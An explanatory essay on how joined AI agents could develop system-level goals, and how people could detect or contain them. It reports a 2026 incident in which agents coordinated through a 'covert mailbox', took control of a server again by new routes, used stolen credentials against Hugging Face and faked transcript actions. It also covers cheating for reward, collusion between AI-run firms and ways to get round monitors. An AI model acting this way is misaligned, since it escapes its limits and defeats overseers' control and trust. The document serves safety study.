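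According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), reviewers who take two seconds over every request, however complicated, are not reading them, and a rejection rate close to zero is another warning sign. Even careful reviewers can judge only what they see. The software company Unless gives the example of an agent that makes a booking at a user's request but causes some harm as a side effect. The request for approval would have looked exactly like what the user wanted.

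### When review loosens in stages

A pilot program in Utah deliberately reduces human checks on an AI system over time. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state let the company Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of review by physicians. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks only a sample each week.

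This is a cautious design. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, it doesn't handle severe acne, and the permission ends on 5 October 2027. Checking a weekly sample can also reveal a common fault fairly soon. If one prescription in 100 is wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one wrong prescription is 18 per cent in a single week (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87 per cent over ten weeks. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance over ten weeks is only 18 per cent.

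The Utah Department of Commerce set a test that Legion, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, must pass before each reduction in physicians' review. Physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and Legion passes if they agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to more than 99 per cent, which allows at most nine.

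Such a test depends on reviewers judging independently. If physicians begin to approve renewals by habit, they will agree with the AI more often, and it will qualify for less review because they are checking less carefully. There is no sign of this in Utah so far. In an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic, physicians agreed with only 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After five months, the pilot was still in its first phase. However, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

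OpenAI's research staff are handing over work to AI agents faster and less formally. The table shows the company's estimates of how often agents finished a research task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

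The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that serves finished models to users. Monitoring is a form of checking, so people may hand over some checking before the hardest engineering. However, watching a training run for faults falls far short of judging whether the resulting model is safe.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide whether to pause or release a system. In the preceding months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But several teams had stopped holding office hours, in which staff helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work.

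By then, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for each day a researcher worked, though this may not mean 3.1 times as much research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher who spent one hour of an eight-hour day reviewing the agents' work would have about two and a half minutes for each hour of it.

### AI that checks AI

When people can't keep up, the obvious remedy is another AI system. Anthropic built an automated check that blocks dangerous commands from Claude Code. *Unless* reports that the check at first missed 12 per cent of dangerous commands and now misses 7 per cent. The check may well be better than a tired person who approves everything.

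A second AI checker could help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 7 per cent and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only about 0.5 per cent (0.07 × 0.07). If the second misses nine-tenths of what the first misses, 6.3 per cent still gets through. The experiments on groups of agents found that copies of one model often fail on the same tasks, so 6.3 per cent is quite plausible for two checkers built on the same model.

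The firm also needs someone who can tell when the checkers are wrong. Data & Society (2026) concludes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people who oversee agents need to know what the agents can and can't do, see enough of their actions, be able to change their behaviour, and intervene in time. A manager who has only approved shift plans may not know what the agents can and can't do. If she has never drawn up a plan herself, she can't easily spot a bad one.

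Of the parts of this mechanism, lost skill has the least direct evidence here. The teachers in the Monash experiment could presumably all grade an essay, so their mistakes show misplaced trust rather than lost ability. OpenAI's cancelled office hours are a small example of how a skill might fade, because researchers get less practice at solving each other's problems, though OpenAI could easily restart the sessions.

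### Parts that nobody can switch off alone

Even skilled staff may be unable to remove a component if the others depend on it. At the furniture firm, the forecaster feeds the purchasing agent, which feeds the scheduler, which feeds the hiring filter. Suppose a component stops when its input stops, the firm loses $10,000 a day for each stopped component, and the directors will accept a loss of up to $25,000 a day to remove a faulty one.

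| Component to switch off | Daily cost in a chain | Daily cost after one more connection |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Scheduler | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Purchasing agent | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Forecaster | $40,000 | $40,000 |

At first the directors can switch off the filter or the scheduler without seriously harming the firm. Then an engineer sends the filter's hiring figures to the forecaster, so that it stops predicting sales of chairs the firm has no staff to make. The forecasts improve, and nobody has a reason to object to the connection. But the chain has become a loop in which stopping any component stops all four, so the directors can no longer switch off any of them without seriously harming the firm.

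Real components would often run for a while on old data, and the firm could keep people ready to take over, but these precautions cost money every day and help only in an emergency. Critch also points out that tightly connected systems tend to gain more connections, because engineers add new ones to fix problems the old ones caused.

Switching off AI systems could do far more harm on the scale of a society. In Critch's third story, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web. The governments decide against it because they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano thinks people could prepare for a widespread failure of automated systems only through a large and expensive effort to depend on them less.

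### What could keep people in charge

One objection is that people will own the AI systems, and owners can usually give orders. A reader of Critch's post asked why a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders would end up harming them, since it could automate completely, trade with the production web and be just as efficient. The objection is a good one, because competition forces a company to produce cheaply but doesn't force it to spend the profits on something its owners dislike.

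Kulveit and colleagues reply that most people live on wages, so faithful companies would protect shareholders but not everyone else. They add that owners can also lose power when an economy changes quickly, as the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Christiano adds that investors may end up surrounded by AI advisers that only persuade them that their money is having an effect. His point applies only if the advisers are already unfaithful, so it doesn't answer the reader's question about a company whose AI is faithful.

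The law can also slow the process. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to help their staff stay aware of automation bias. In Utah, a company needs the state's agreement before AI can prescribe, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these agreements as temporary and supervised. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. A country that keeps strict rules may also fall behind one that doesn't. These are reasons to expect pressure on the rules, but they don't show that the rules will be weakened. Medicines and aircraft remain heavily regulated even though looser rules would save companies money.

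Competition between suppliers should help customers too. If a purchasing agent works badly, the furniture firm can buy another, and a vendor whose systems are easy to check and remove may win business from one whose systems aren't. Critch would answer that a new supplier replaces an agent but leaves the process unchanged. The firm is just as automated as before and still has no planners, so changing supplier protects it from a bad vendor much better than from its own dependence on automation. Changing also gets harder once the memory files, pass marks and connections are built around the old product.

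Some critics think these stories leave out force. Another reader of Critch's post objected that people who were losing everything would turn to the police and the army, so AI could keep control only if it commanded stronger forces. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments have always needed soldiers who might refuse an order, but they expect AI to weaken this check as states automate policing and defence. Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order that the automated systems ignore. If the critics are right, a society that lost a great deal of influence through ordinary business decisions could still take it back, though with serious harm, as long as people made up most of its police and armed forces.

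## How a system-level goal could be detected

A test for a system-level goal has to examine the components together. By definition, no component has the goal, so reading each component's instructions will never reveal it. One test, borrowed from information theory, measures whether the whole system contains information about its own future that its parts lack. Another checks whether a supposed goal predicts the system's behaviour. The most direct test is to interfere with the system and see whether it recovers.

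### Information that only the whole contains

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p stands for probability and the sum covers every combination of values. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and knowing X tells us nothing about Y.

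*Synergy* is information about an outcome that several components carry jointly and none carries alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for it in groups of AI agents with a score adapted from earlier work by Fernando Rosas and others:

score = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

V describes the whole group, and Xₖ is what agent k does. A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the agents' separate states do.

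Suppose two purchasing agents each order either oak or pine every week. Agent A chooses by tossing a coin. Agent B sees A's choice and orders the same wood if their orders matched last week, or the other wood if they differed. If oak is 0 and pine is 1, the individual orders vary at random but their parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd, stays the same. Let V be whether the orders match, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Seeing both orders this week gives 1 bit of information about whether next week's will match, while seeing only one gives 0 bits. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

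Suppose instead that the agents are exact copies, and a single coin toss at the start decided whether both would always order oak or always order pine. V is the wood they order. The pair's order this week again gives 1 bit of information about next week's, but so does each agent's order alone, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. With ten copies, it would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

The score subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it, which can hide real synergy. This can happen when each agent places two orders a week, one under the matching rule and one as a copy.

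| What the agents do | Whole pair | Agent A alone | Agent B alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve whether their orders match | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Copy one permanent choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Both at once | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

A group of copies could therefore coordinate closely and still score zero or less. This is a serious weakness of the score for AI safety, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In the July 2026 incident, hundreds of agents joined the same attack, and if each agent's behaviour predicted what the group would do next, the score could have been far below zero.

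### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tested the score on a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all reason alike get stuck, because if all ten name the same number, the total is a multiple of ten. They can reach 130 or 140 but not 137, which they could reach if seven of them named 14 and three named 13.

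Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to keep halving the range of possible guesses. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

A short record can produce a positive score by chance, so Riedl compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its record. Some shuffles swapped guesses between agents within a round, which hid who had guessed what. Others rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which broke up the agents' coordination over longer stretches.

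When each group was tested separately, only about 3.5 per cent scored significantly above their shuffled records at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Pooling the groups gave strong evidence of synergy with every prompt. Pooling can reveal an effect too weak to see in any one group, and here the median score was only 0.07 bits above the shuffled baseline after steady trends were removed. A safety reviewer usually has one system to judge and would have to run it many times to learn anything from this score.

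A different test in the same study measured synergy between two agents at a time and found it in about 32 per cent of individual groups. But the result depended on the baseline. In a stricter version that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, Riedl first removed steady trends from the data. Groups with the plain and persona prompts then showed synergy, and groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that keep halving the range, the result reversed.

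The prompt to think about others changed how the groups behaved. The guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only with that prompt. But groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts, and synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy, which Riedl interprets as agents sharing a direction while making different contributions. Three of four other models gave similar results, but all the evidence comes from one simple game.

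### A standard for claims of emergence

A year later, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argued that researchers should not call a group's behaviour emergent without a measurement of this kind. A group of agents may beat a single agent only by adding up separate work, but people often describe such a result as the whole being more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas propose to call behaviour emergent only if the parts together carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task, so that others can test the claim and show if it is false.

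Their method also repairs the problem with copies. For two agents A and B, it splits the information about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

One common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts that A and B carry separately. The copies then have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy, instead of a score of −1. The agents that do both at once have 1 bit of each, so the redundancy no longer cancels out the synergy.

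Researchers have proposed several other rules for redundancy, but some of the requirements behind them contradict one another, so two careful people could get different amounts of synergy from the same records. The number of terms also grows so quickly that a full calculation is impractical for six or more agents, which is why Riedl used pairs and triplets. A group of 1,200 agents has about 720,000 pairs, and checking them all could still miss a pattern among three agents. For example, if three agents redraw their orders at random but preserve whether the number of pine orders is even or odd, any two of them look unrelated.

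Riedl and Rosas make a good argument about what should count as evidence. For groups of agents, though, they rely on Riedl's guessing game and add no new experiment, so their paper doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

### Why synergy is not a goal

The two agents with the matching rule have as much synergy as a yes-or-no outcome allows, but they do not steer towards anything. Suppose their orders have matched for months, and then the director overrides one order, so this week's orders differ. From then on, B's rule keeps the orders different instead of restoring the match.

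A system can also maintain an outcome without any synergy. Suppose three copies store the same order, and every week they correct any copy that differs from the other two. If someone alters one copy, the others restore it. The score is 1 − 3 = −2 bits, because each copy predicts the order by itself. The order is not a system-level goal, since each copy stores it. But the example fits Riedl and Rosas's general point that redundancy makes a system robust while synergy makes it fragile. A system that maintains an outcome reliably may therefore have a low score.

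Riedl also warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness, since very simple systems show it too. A positive score is most useful as a reason to test a group as a whole instead of one agent at a time.

### Testing for goals in behaviour and inside the model

A test for goals needs a proposed outcome. The 2024 measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues compares predictions based on that outcome with guessing. It covers sets of decisions as well as single ones, so one could in principle apply it to several agents together. It works with logs of past behaviour, and one can use it to search a family of goals when nobody knows which one to propose. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in some unknown way.

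The measure adds up over decisions, so a group can score higher than its members without being one purposeful unit. Ten mice like the one that scored 0.19, each in its own maze, score 1.9 together. For a group, it makes more sense to compare the supposed goal with the members' own goals than with guessing.

Suppose the furniture firm's director makes a series of changes, each with two possible results. If she assumes that the system wants to drop unpredictable products, she gives the actual result a probability of 0.8 each time. If she assumes only that each component does its own task, she gives it 0.75. Predictions based on the system-level goal are better than guessing by ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 per change, but better than predictions based on the components' own tasks by only ln(0.8/0.75) = 0.06.

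An investigator testing for a system-level goal should not require it to predict the system's behaviour better than a complete simulation of every component. Such a simulation would predict the behaviour at least as well as any goal could, even for an actor-critic pair, which does pursue something that neither part aims for.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further difficulty with outcomes that would happen anyway. If every path in the maze leads into a black hole, the mouse ends up there whether or not it wants to. Similarly, if customers are losing interest in benches, production will fall under any system, so the director needs some idea of what would have happened without this one.

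An agent may also fail to reach a goal it has, or behave well because that happens to serve a different goal, so behaviour alone can mislead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined behavioural tests with measurements inside the model. Their agent, built on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grid mazes towards a marked square. They rotated and mirrored the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. The agent did about equally well, which suggests that it was responding to the goal and not to familiar layouts.

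The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The success rate was 98.9 per cent, so an observer who counted only successes would have missed this attraction.

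Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered some of the agent's planned moves and a rough map of the maze that included the agent's position and the goal. The agent's actions mostly fitted this map. The map helps to separate mistakes from goals, since a move that is wrong in the real maze may be sensible on the agent's inaccurate map.

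These methods have not yet been applied to a whole system. Arghal and colleagues studied one agent in mazes that it could see completely. A group is harder to study because an agent that sees another move away from a reward cannot tell whether the other is bluffing or is poor at detecting rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest using simulations to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges among interacting agents, without assuming that a goal inside each agent causes it.

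In a group of models, an auditor would instead use probes to tell whether a goal belongs to one model or to the whole system. If a probe showed that the orchestrator represented the suspected outcome and planned for it, the goal would belong to the orchestrator. With a system-level goal, probes should show no such representation or planning in any individual model. But probes can miss things, so finding nothing is weak evidence, and the auditor would also have to examine the memory file, the task queue and the checker's pass mark.

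### Interfering and watching for recovery

Suppose hand-carved benches take up 5 per cent of the furniture firm's workshop hours, and the director suspects that the joined system is keeping them there. She writes down this prediction, makes a change that raises the share, and waits eight weeks. She then calculates how much of the rise the system has undone:

part undone = (share just after the change − share eight weeks later) / (share just after the change − share before it).

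With invented figures, her results might look like this.

| What the director changes | Just after | Eight weeks later | Part undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the timber budget | 25% | 7% | 90% |
| Hires more carvers | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Replaces the forecaster with another vendor's | 20% | 8% | 80% |
| Restores the timber budget and stops the components from adapting | 25% | 24% | 5% |

The system undoes most of the rise after three different changes, including the removal of a component. When the director freezes the memory file, the pass marks and the forecaster's tuning, the benches keep their hours. This would be fairly good evidence that the components reach the outcome by adapting to one another.

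She would still need controls. If she gave an ordinary chair more hours and those hours also fell back, the system might be returning to old plans, whatever the product. She could also repeat the test on several copies of the system, in case a slump in sales explained the first result.

Replacing components one at a time can help to locate a goal, but the result is easy to misread. If the benches stop losing hours only when she replaces the orchestrator, the goal may have been the orchestrator's, or the orchestrator may have been a necessary part without having the goal, like the critic in an actor-critic pair. To find out, she could run the orchestrator with simple substitutes for the other components. If it still works against the benches, the goal is the orchestrator's own.

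Running these tests on a copy would avoid disrupting the firm's real production, but the system might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with bad goals could behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, when that was useful to it.

Events at OpenAI resembled an unplanned version of this test. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of its package server on 26 June. The company revoked the agents' credentials when it rebuilt the server in early July. On 13 July, agents regained control through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running another internal model did so again, using key material and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage. The same outcome therefore recurred twice, by new routes and with different agents.

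A simpler explanation for that behavior, which looks a lot like a system restoring its goal, is that agents with similar training and similar obstacles may seek the same access independently. On 8 May, before the first message board existed, a single agent that needed some files for a spreadsheet task tried to use a flaw in the server to reach the internet. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same agents in a sealed environment with no contact and no leftover files. If the agents sought administrator access just as often, researchers would not need a group goal to explain the behavior.

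### Warnings that nobody put together

Such tests are of little use if nobody suspects that a group exists. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, a scan of the internal network for ways to connect. The alert led staff to the message board, but they did not stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication.

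The staff treated this as a security fault, removing a shared credential and blocking the vulnerable routes into the server. Someone who had connected the late-May observations, the scan and the break-in might have seen that agents in supposedly separate tests were working together. OpenAI is now writing rules that make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

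OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and they covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI found afterwards that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then, however, OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitors it had in early July might have done less well.

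The agents also made detection easier by writing openly about what they were doing. One called the shared server "a covert mailbox among agents". If a goal belonged only to the whole system, there might be no agent that wrote it down. In the furniture firm, a monitor would find the forecaster reasoning about accuracy and the scheduler reasoning about idle hours, and neither would mention getting rid of benches. Reading agents' reasoning therefore works better for catching agents that knowingly work together than for finding a goal that arises from their interaction.

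The records themselves may be false. Wijk and colleagues found faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one case an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments in deceiving an imagined grader. More skilful fakes would be harder to spot and would corrupt any measure calculated from the records.

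### More records than people can read

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and about 63,000 were messages. The transcripts were harder to review because they often ran to many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years.

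AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigators. They cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worry that the analysts may also have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, an error that could make many separate agents look like a single one.

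GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run some of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have. They checked what they could against samples. For example, they searched for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

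The records also lacked information needed to test for a group goal. A measure like Riedl's depends on knowing the order of actions, but the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. OpenAI had also chosen most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used it. Those agents' transcripts could have shown how much of the same behaviour agents produce when they work alone.

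## How it could be prevented

A firm can take precautions before it has proved that its AI system has a goal of its own. Many of these precautions also protect against ordinary faults and against agents that knowingly break rules together. Nobody has tried most of the proposed designs on a large working system, so they are supported more by argument than by test results.

### Limits on what can join

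The simplest precaution is to leave some components unconnected. If every new connection in the furniture firm had needed approval from someone responsible for the whole system, the firm might have accepted slightly worse forecasts and avoided the loop that made every component too costly to switch off.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes building AI systems from agents that developers deliberately limit. A defined scope would set what each agent can observe, which tools it can use and what kinds of message it can accept or send. For example, no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at once. Otherwise a stranger could plant an instruction on a web page and get the agent to send out the private data.

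The orchestrator needs limits too. If it can see everything and use every tool, the designers have only rebuilt the single powerful agent one level higher. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting orchestrators to routing tasks, or using several independent ones that check each other, with people deciding safety-critical cases.

Their argument draws on firms, markets and living bodies, where limited members achieve a lot together. They accept that limited agents will deliver less general ability for the same computing power, and that researchers can't yet say which limits would produce a desired set of abilities. The argument also has a gap, because narrow parts limit the damage a system can do and make it easier to inspect, but don't rule out a goal that belongs to the whole system. The tools that kept dropping hand-carved benches were all narrow, and the goal came from how they adapted to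 one another.

Agents can also get around a limit by asking another agent for help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as the "confused deputy" problem. For example, if the firm's scheduler isn't allowed to spend money, it could ask the purchasing agent to pay for overtime, and the purchasing agent might assume that somebody had approved the request. The report recommends narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and checking them again at every sensitive action. If the orchestrator may spend $5,000 and passes on authority to spend $1,000, no agent further down should be able to spend more than $1,000.

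Isolation failed in July 2026 because OpenAI's separate sandboxes shared a package server. OpenAI has since built controls meant to ensure that breaking into one workload or service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends placing such controls outside the sandbox, where the agents can't change them. A simple program can restrain a much more capable one this way, because a network rule can block the internet without understanding what an agent is planning. But this works only for conditions that someone can state exactly, such as "no connection to the internet", and "no shared purpose" is too vague to enforce this way.

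Complete isolation would also make most agents useless, because their economic value comes from affecting the outside world. But each channel they use to do that is a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem.

### Rules for agents that interact

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes letting agents trade services inside a controlled market, called a sandbox economy. It classifies such economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily things pass in and out. Without intervention, the likely result is an unplanned economy with open boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues instead want a designed economy in which people define and monitor every channel to the outside.

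In such a market, the furniture firm's purchasing agent would register under a cryptographic identity tied to the firm, and its registered role would determine which tools and data it could use. Before taking on a risky job, it would have to deposit money, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. A tamper-resistant ledger would record its dealings, and a bad record could exclude it from further trade. Agents would also pay higher fees for activity that harmed others, such as filling a shared database with near-duplicates, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.

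Market rules would be the first of four layers of defence, followed by minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring with human overseers, and outside regulation that includes liability and insurance. Under the market rules, circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges would slow or halt activity if transactions between agents suddenly multiplied, and monitors would look for any cluster of agents that was becoming unusually stable, capable and rich in resources.

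The layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons, and Tomašev and colleagues identify several ways they could fail together. Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, so some triggers would have to stay secret. A capable group of agents could send human reviewers more requests than they can handle. Safer agents may cost more to run and lose business to less safe ones, unless customers pay extra for certification. Whoever gains control of the central registry, whether a company or the agents themselves, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed.

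*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) takes up this proposal. It argues that training each agent well isn't enough, because agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion when they deal with one another repeatedly. It proposes writing the rules as a *governance graph*, a public diagram of the states an agent can be in, such as good standing or suspension, and of what moves it between them.

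A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, contains the best test of any of these market rules. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much to produce of two products. Prices fell as output rose, so the firms could earn more if each took one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers measured this division of the market partly by summing the squares of the firms' market shares for each product. An even split gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. If one firm sells 80 units and the other sells 5, the result is (80/85)² + (5/85)² = 0.89. They compared these figures with what competition would produce and graded each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

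With no rules, the average grade was 3.1 and half of the 90 runs showed severe collusion. A written ban in the firms' prompts did not reliably help. In the third condition, one program searched the public sales figures for signs of collusion, and another gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, with ways to regain good standing. The average grade fell to 1.8, and only 5 of 90 runs showed severe collusion. The programs never directly changed the firms' production decisions, so the firms were responding to the penalties and to notices about their status.

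The theory behind the penalties is simple. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, then a firm has no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ.

The two furniture firms in the earlier pricing example each earned 50 a month with high prices and 10 after a price war, so high prices earned each firm an extra 40 a month. If they are caught one month in five, the penalty has to be at least 200. If they learn to disguise what they are doing and are caught only one month in twenty, it has to be at least 800.

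This is good evidence that enforced penalties work better than written bans, at least for a known kind of harm that leaves a visible trace. The average grade of 1.8 was still close to what the researchers call moderate collusion, and they tested only markets with two firms. A system-level goal would be harder to police this way, because nobody would have written a rule against dropping benches before noticing that benches were disappearing. It is also unclear which component should pay the fine, since none of them has the goal, and the others might adapt to whatever the fined component did next.

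### Tracing actions to agents and owners

Penalties require knowing which agent acted and for whom. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes what a system for tracing agents would need. *Identity binding* links an agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep this link private and reveal it only when the law requires. *Certification* provides assurance about facts such as which tools the agent can use. An *agent ID* collects this information for one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model may have different users and behave differently.

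An ID helps only if the other party recognises it, and someone who wants to hide can strip identifying data from a message. Chan and colleagues note that some other tools are useful even if few others adopt them, including ways for a user to intervene in an agent's actions or undo them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that never registered. Someone who encounters an unknown agent gives it distinctive text to read, called a canary, and the agent's vendor searches for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries identified the agent almost every time when nobody tried to evade them. A more robust kind relied on meaning instead of exact wording, so removing it would also damage the agent's work.

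Inside a firm, the records should also show who delegated what to whom. But even complete records may not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues describe *diffuse causation*, in which harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Harm from a system-level goal would probably arise this way. They propose assigning responsibility to people in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding the guilty agent afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that infrastructure for agents is less mature for detecting and remedying harm.

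### OpenAI's changes to training and operations

OpenAI is also trying to change how its agents behave. They had kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, so OpenAI now trains models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. Its graders now assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

A simple example shows why both changes matter. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, and estimates that it has a 5 per cent chance of solving the task honestly and a 40 per cent chance of cheating undetected. If stopping earns nothing, cheating has the highest expected reward. A reward of 0.3 for stopping is higher than the 0.05 expected from honest effort, but still lower than the 0.4 expected from cheating. The developer has to increase the reward for stopping or catch more cheating. A reward of 0.5 would be enough, but it would also give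 the agent a reason to give up on any hard task it thought it had less than an even chance of solving. OpenAI intends to reward only correct reports that a task is broken. That requires a grader that can tell impossible tasks from difficult ones, which may be hard for a test like ExploitGym, where some tasks have no known solution.

OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task when they meet persuasive peers or find exposed passwords. This addresses cases like the one in which an agent resumed an attack because another agent had written "GO". If the training is too broad, agents may also ignore warnings from their peers. The remedies fit the causes OpenAI identified, so there is reason to expect some benefit, but future groups of agents may fail in other ways.

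OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new form of monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of the activity. A separate 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm starts after the alert.

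Most importantly, this rule requires a pause when there is doubt. In early July, OpenAI repaired its server and restarted the tests before it understood what the agents' messages meant. Even under the new rule, an hour could pass before activity stops, and the cheat in DeepMind's mathematics experiment took only 27 minutes to spread. OpenAI estimates that its later monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so a one-hour limit would still have left time to stop them. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down automatically, which would be faster but would make false alarms more disruptive.

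### Safeguards that biology suggests

If joined AI systems could become something like new evolutionary individuals, people could try to prevent this by withholding the conditions it requires. Nobody has tested these safeguards on AI systems, so the argument for them relies on the comparison with biology.

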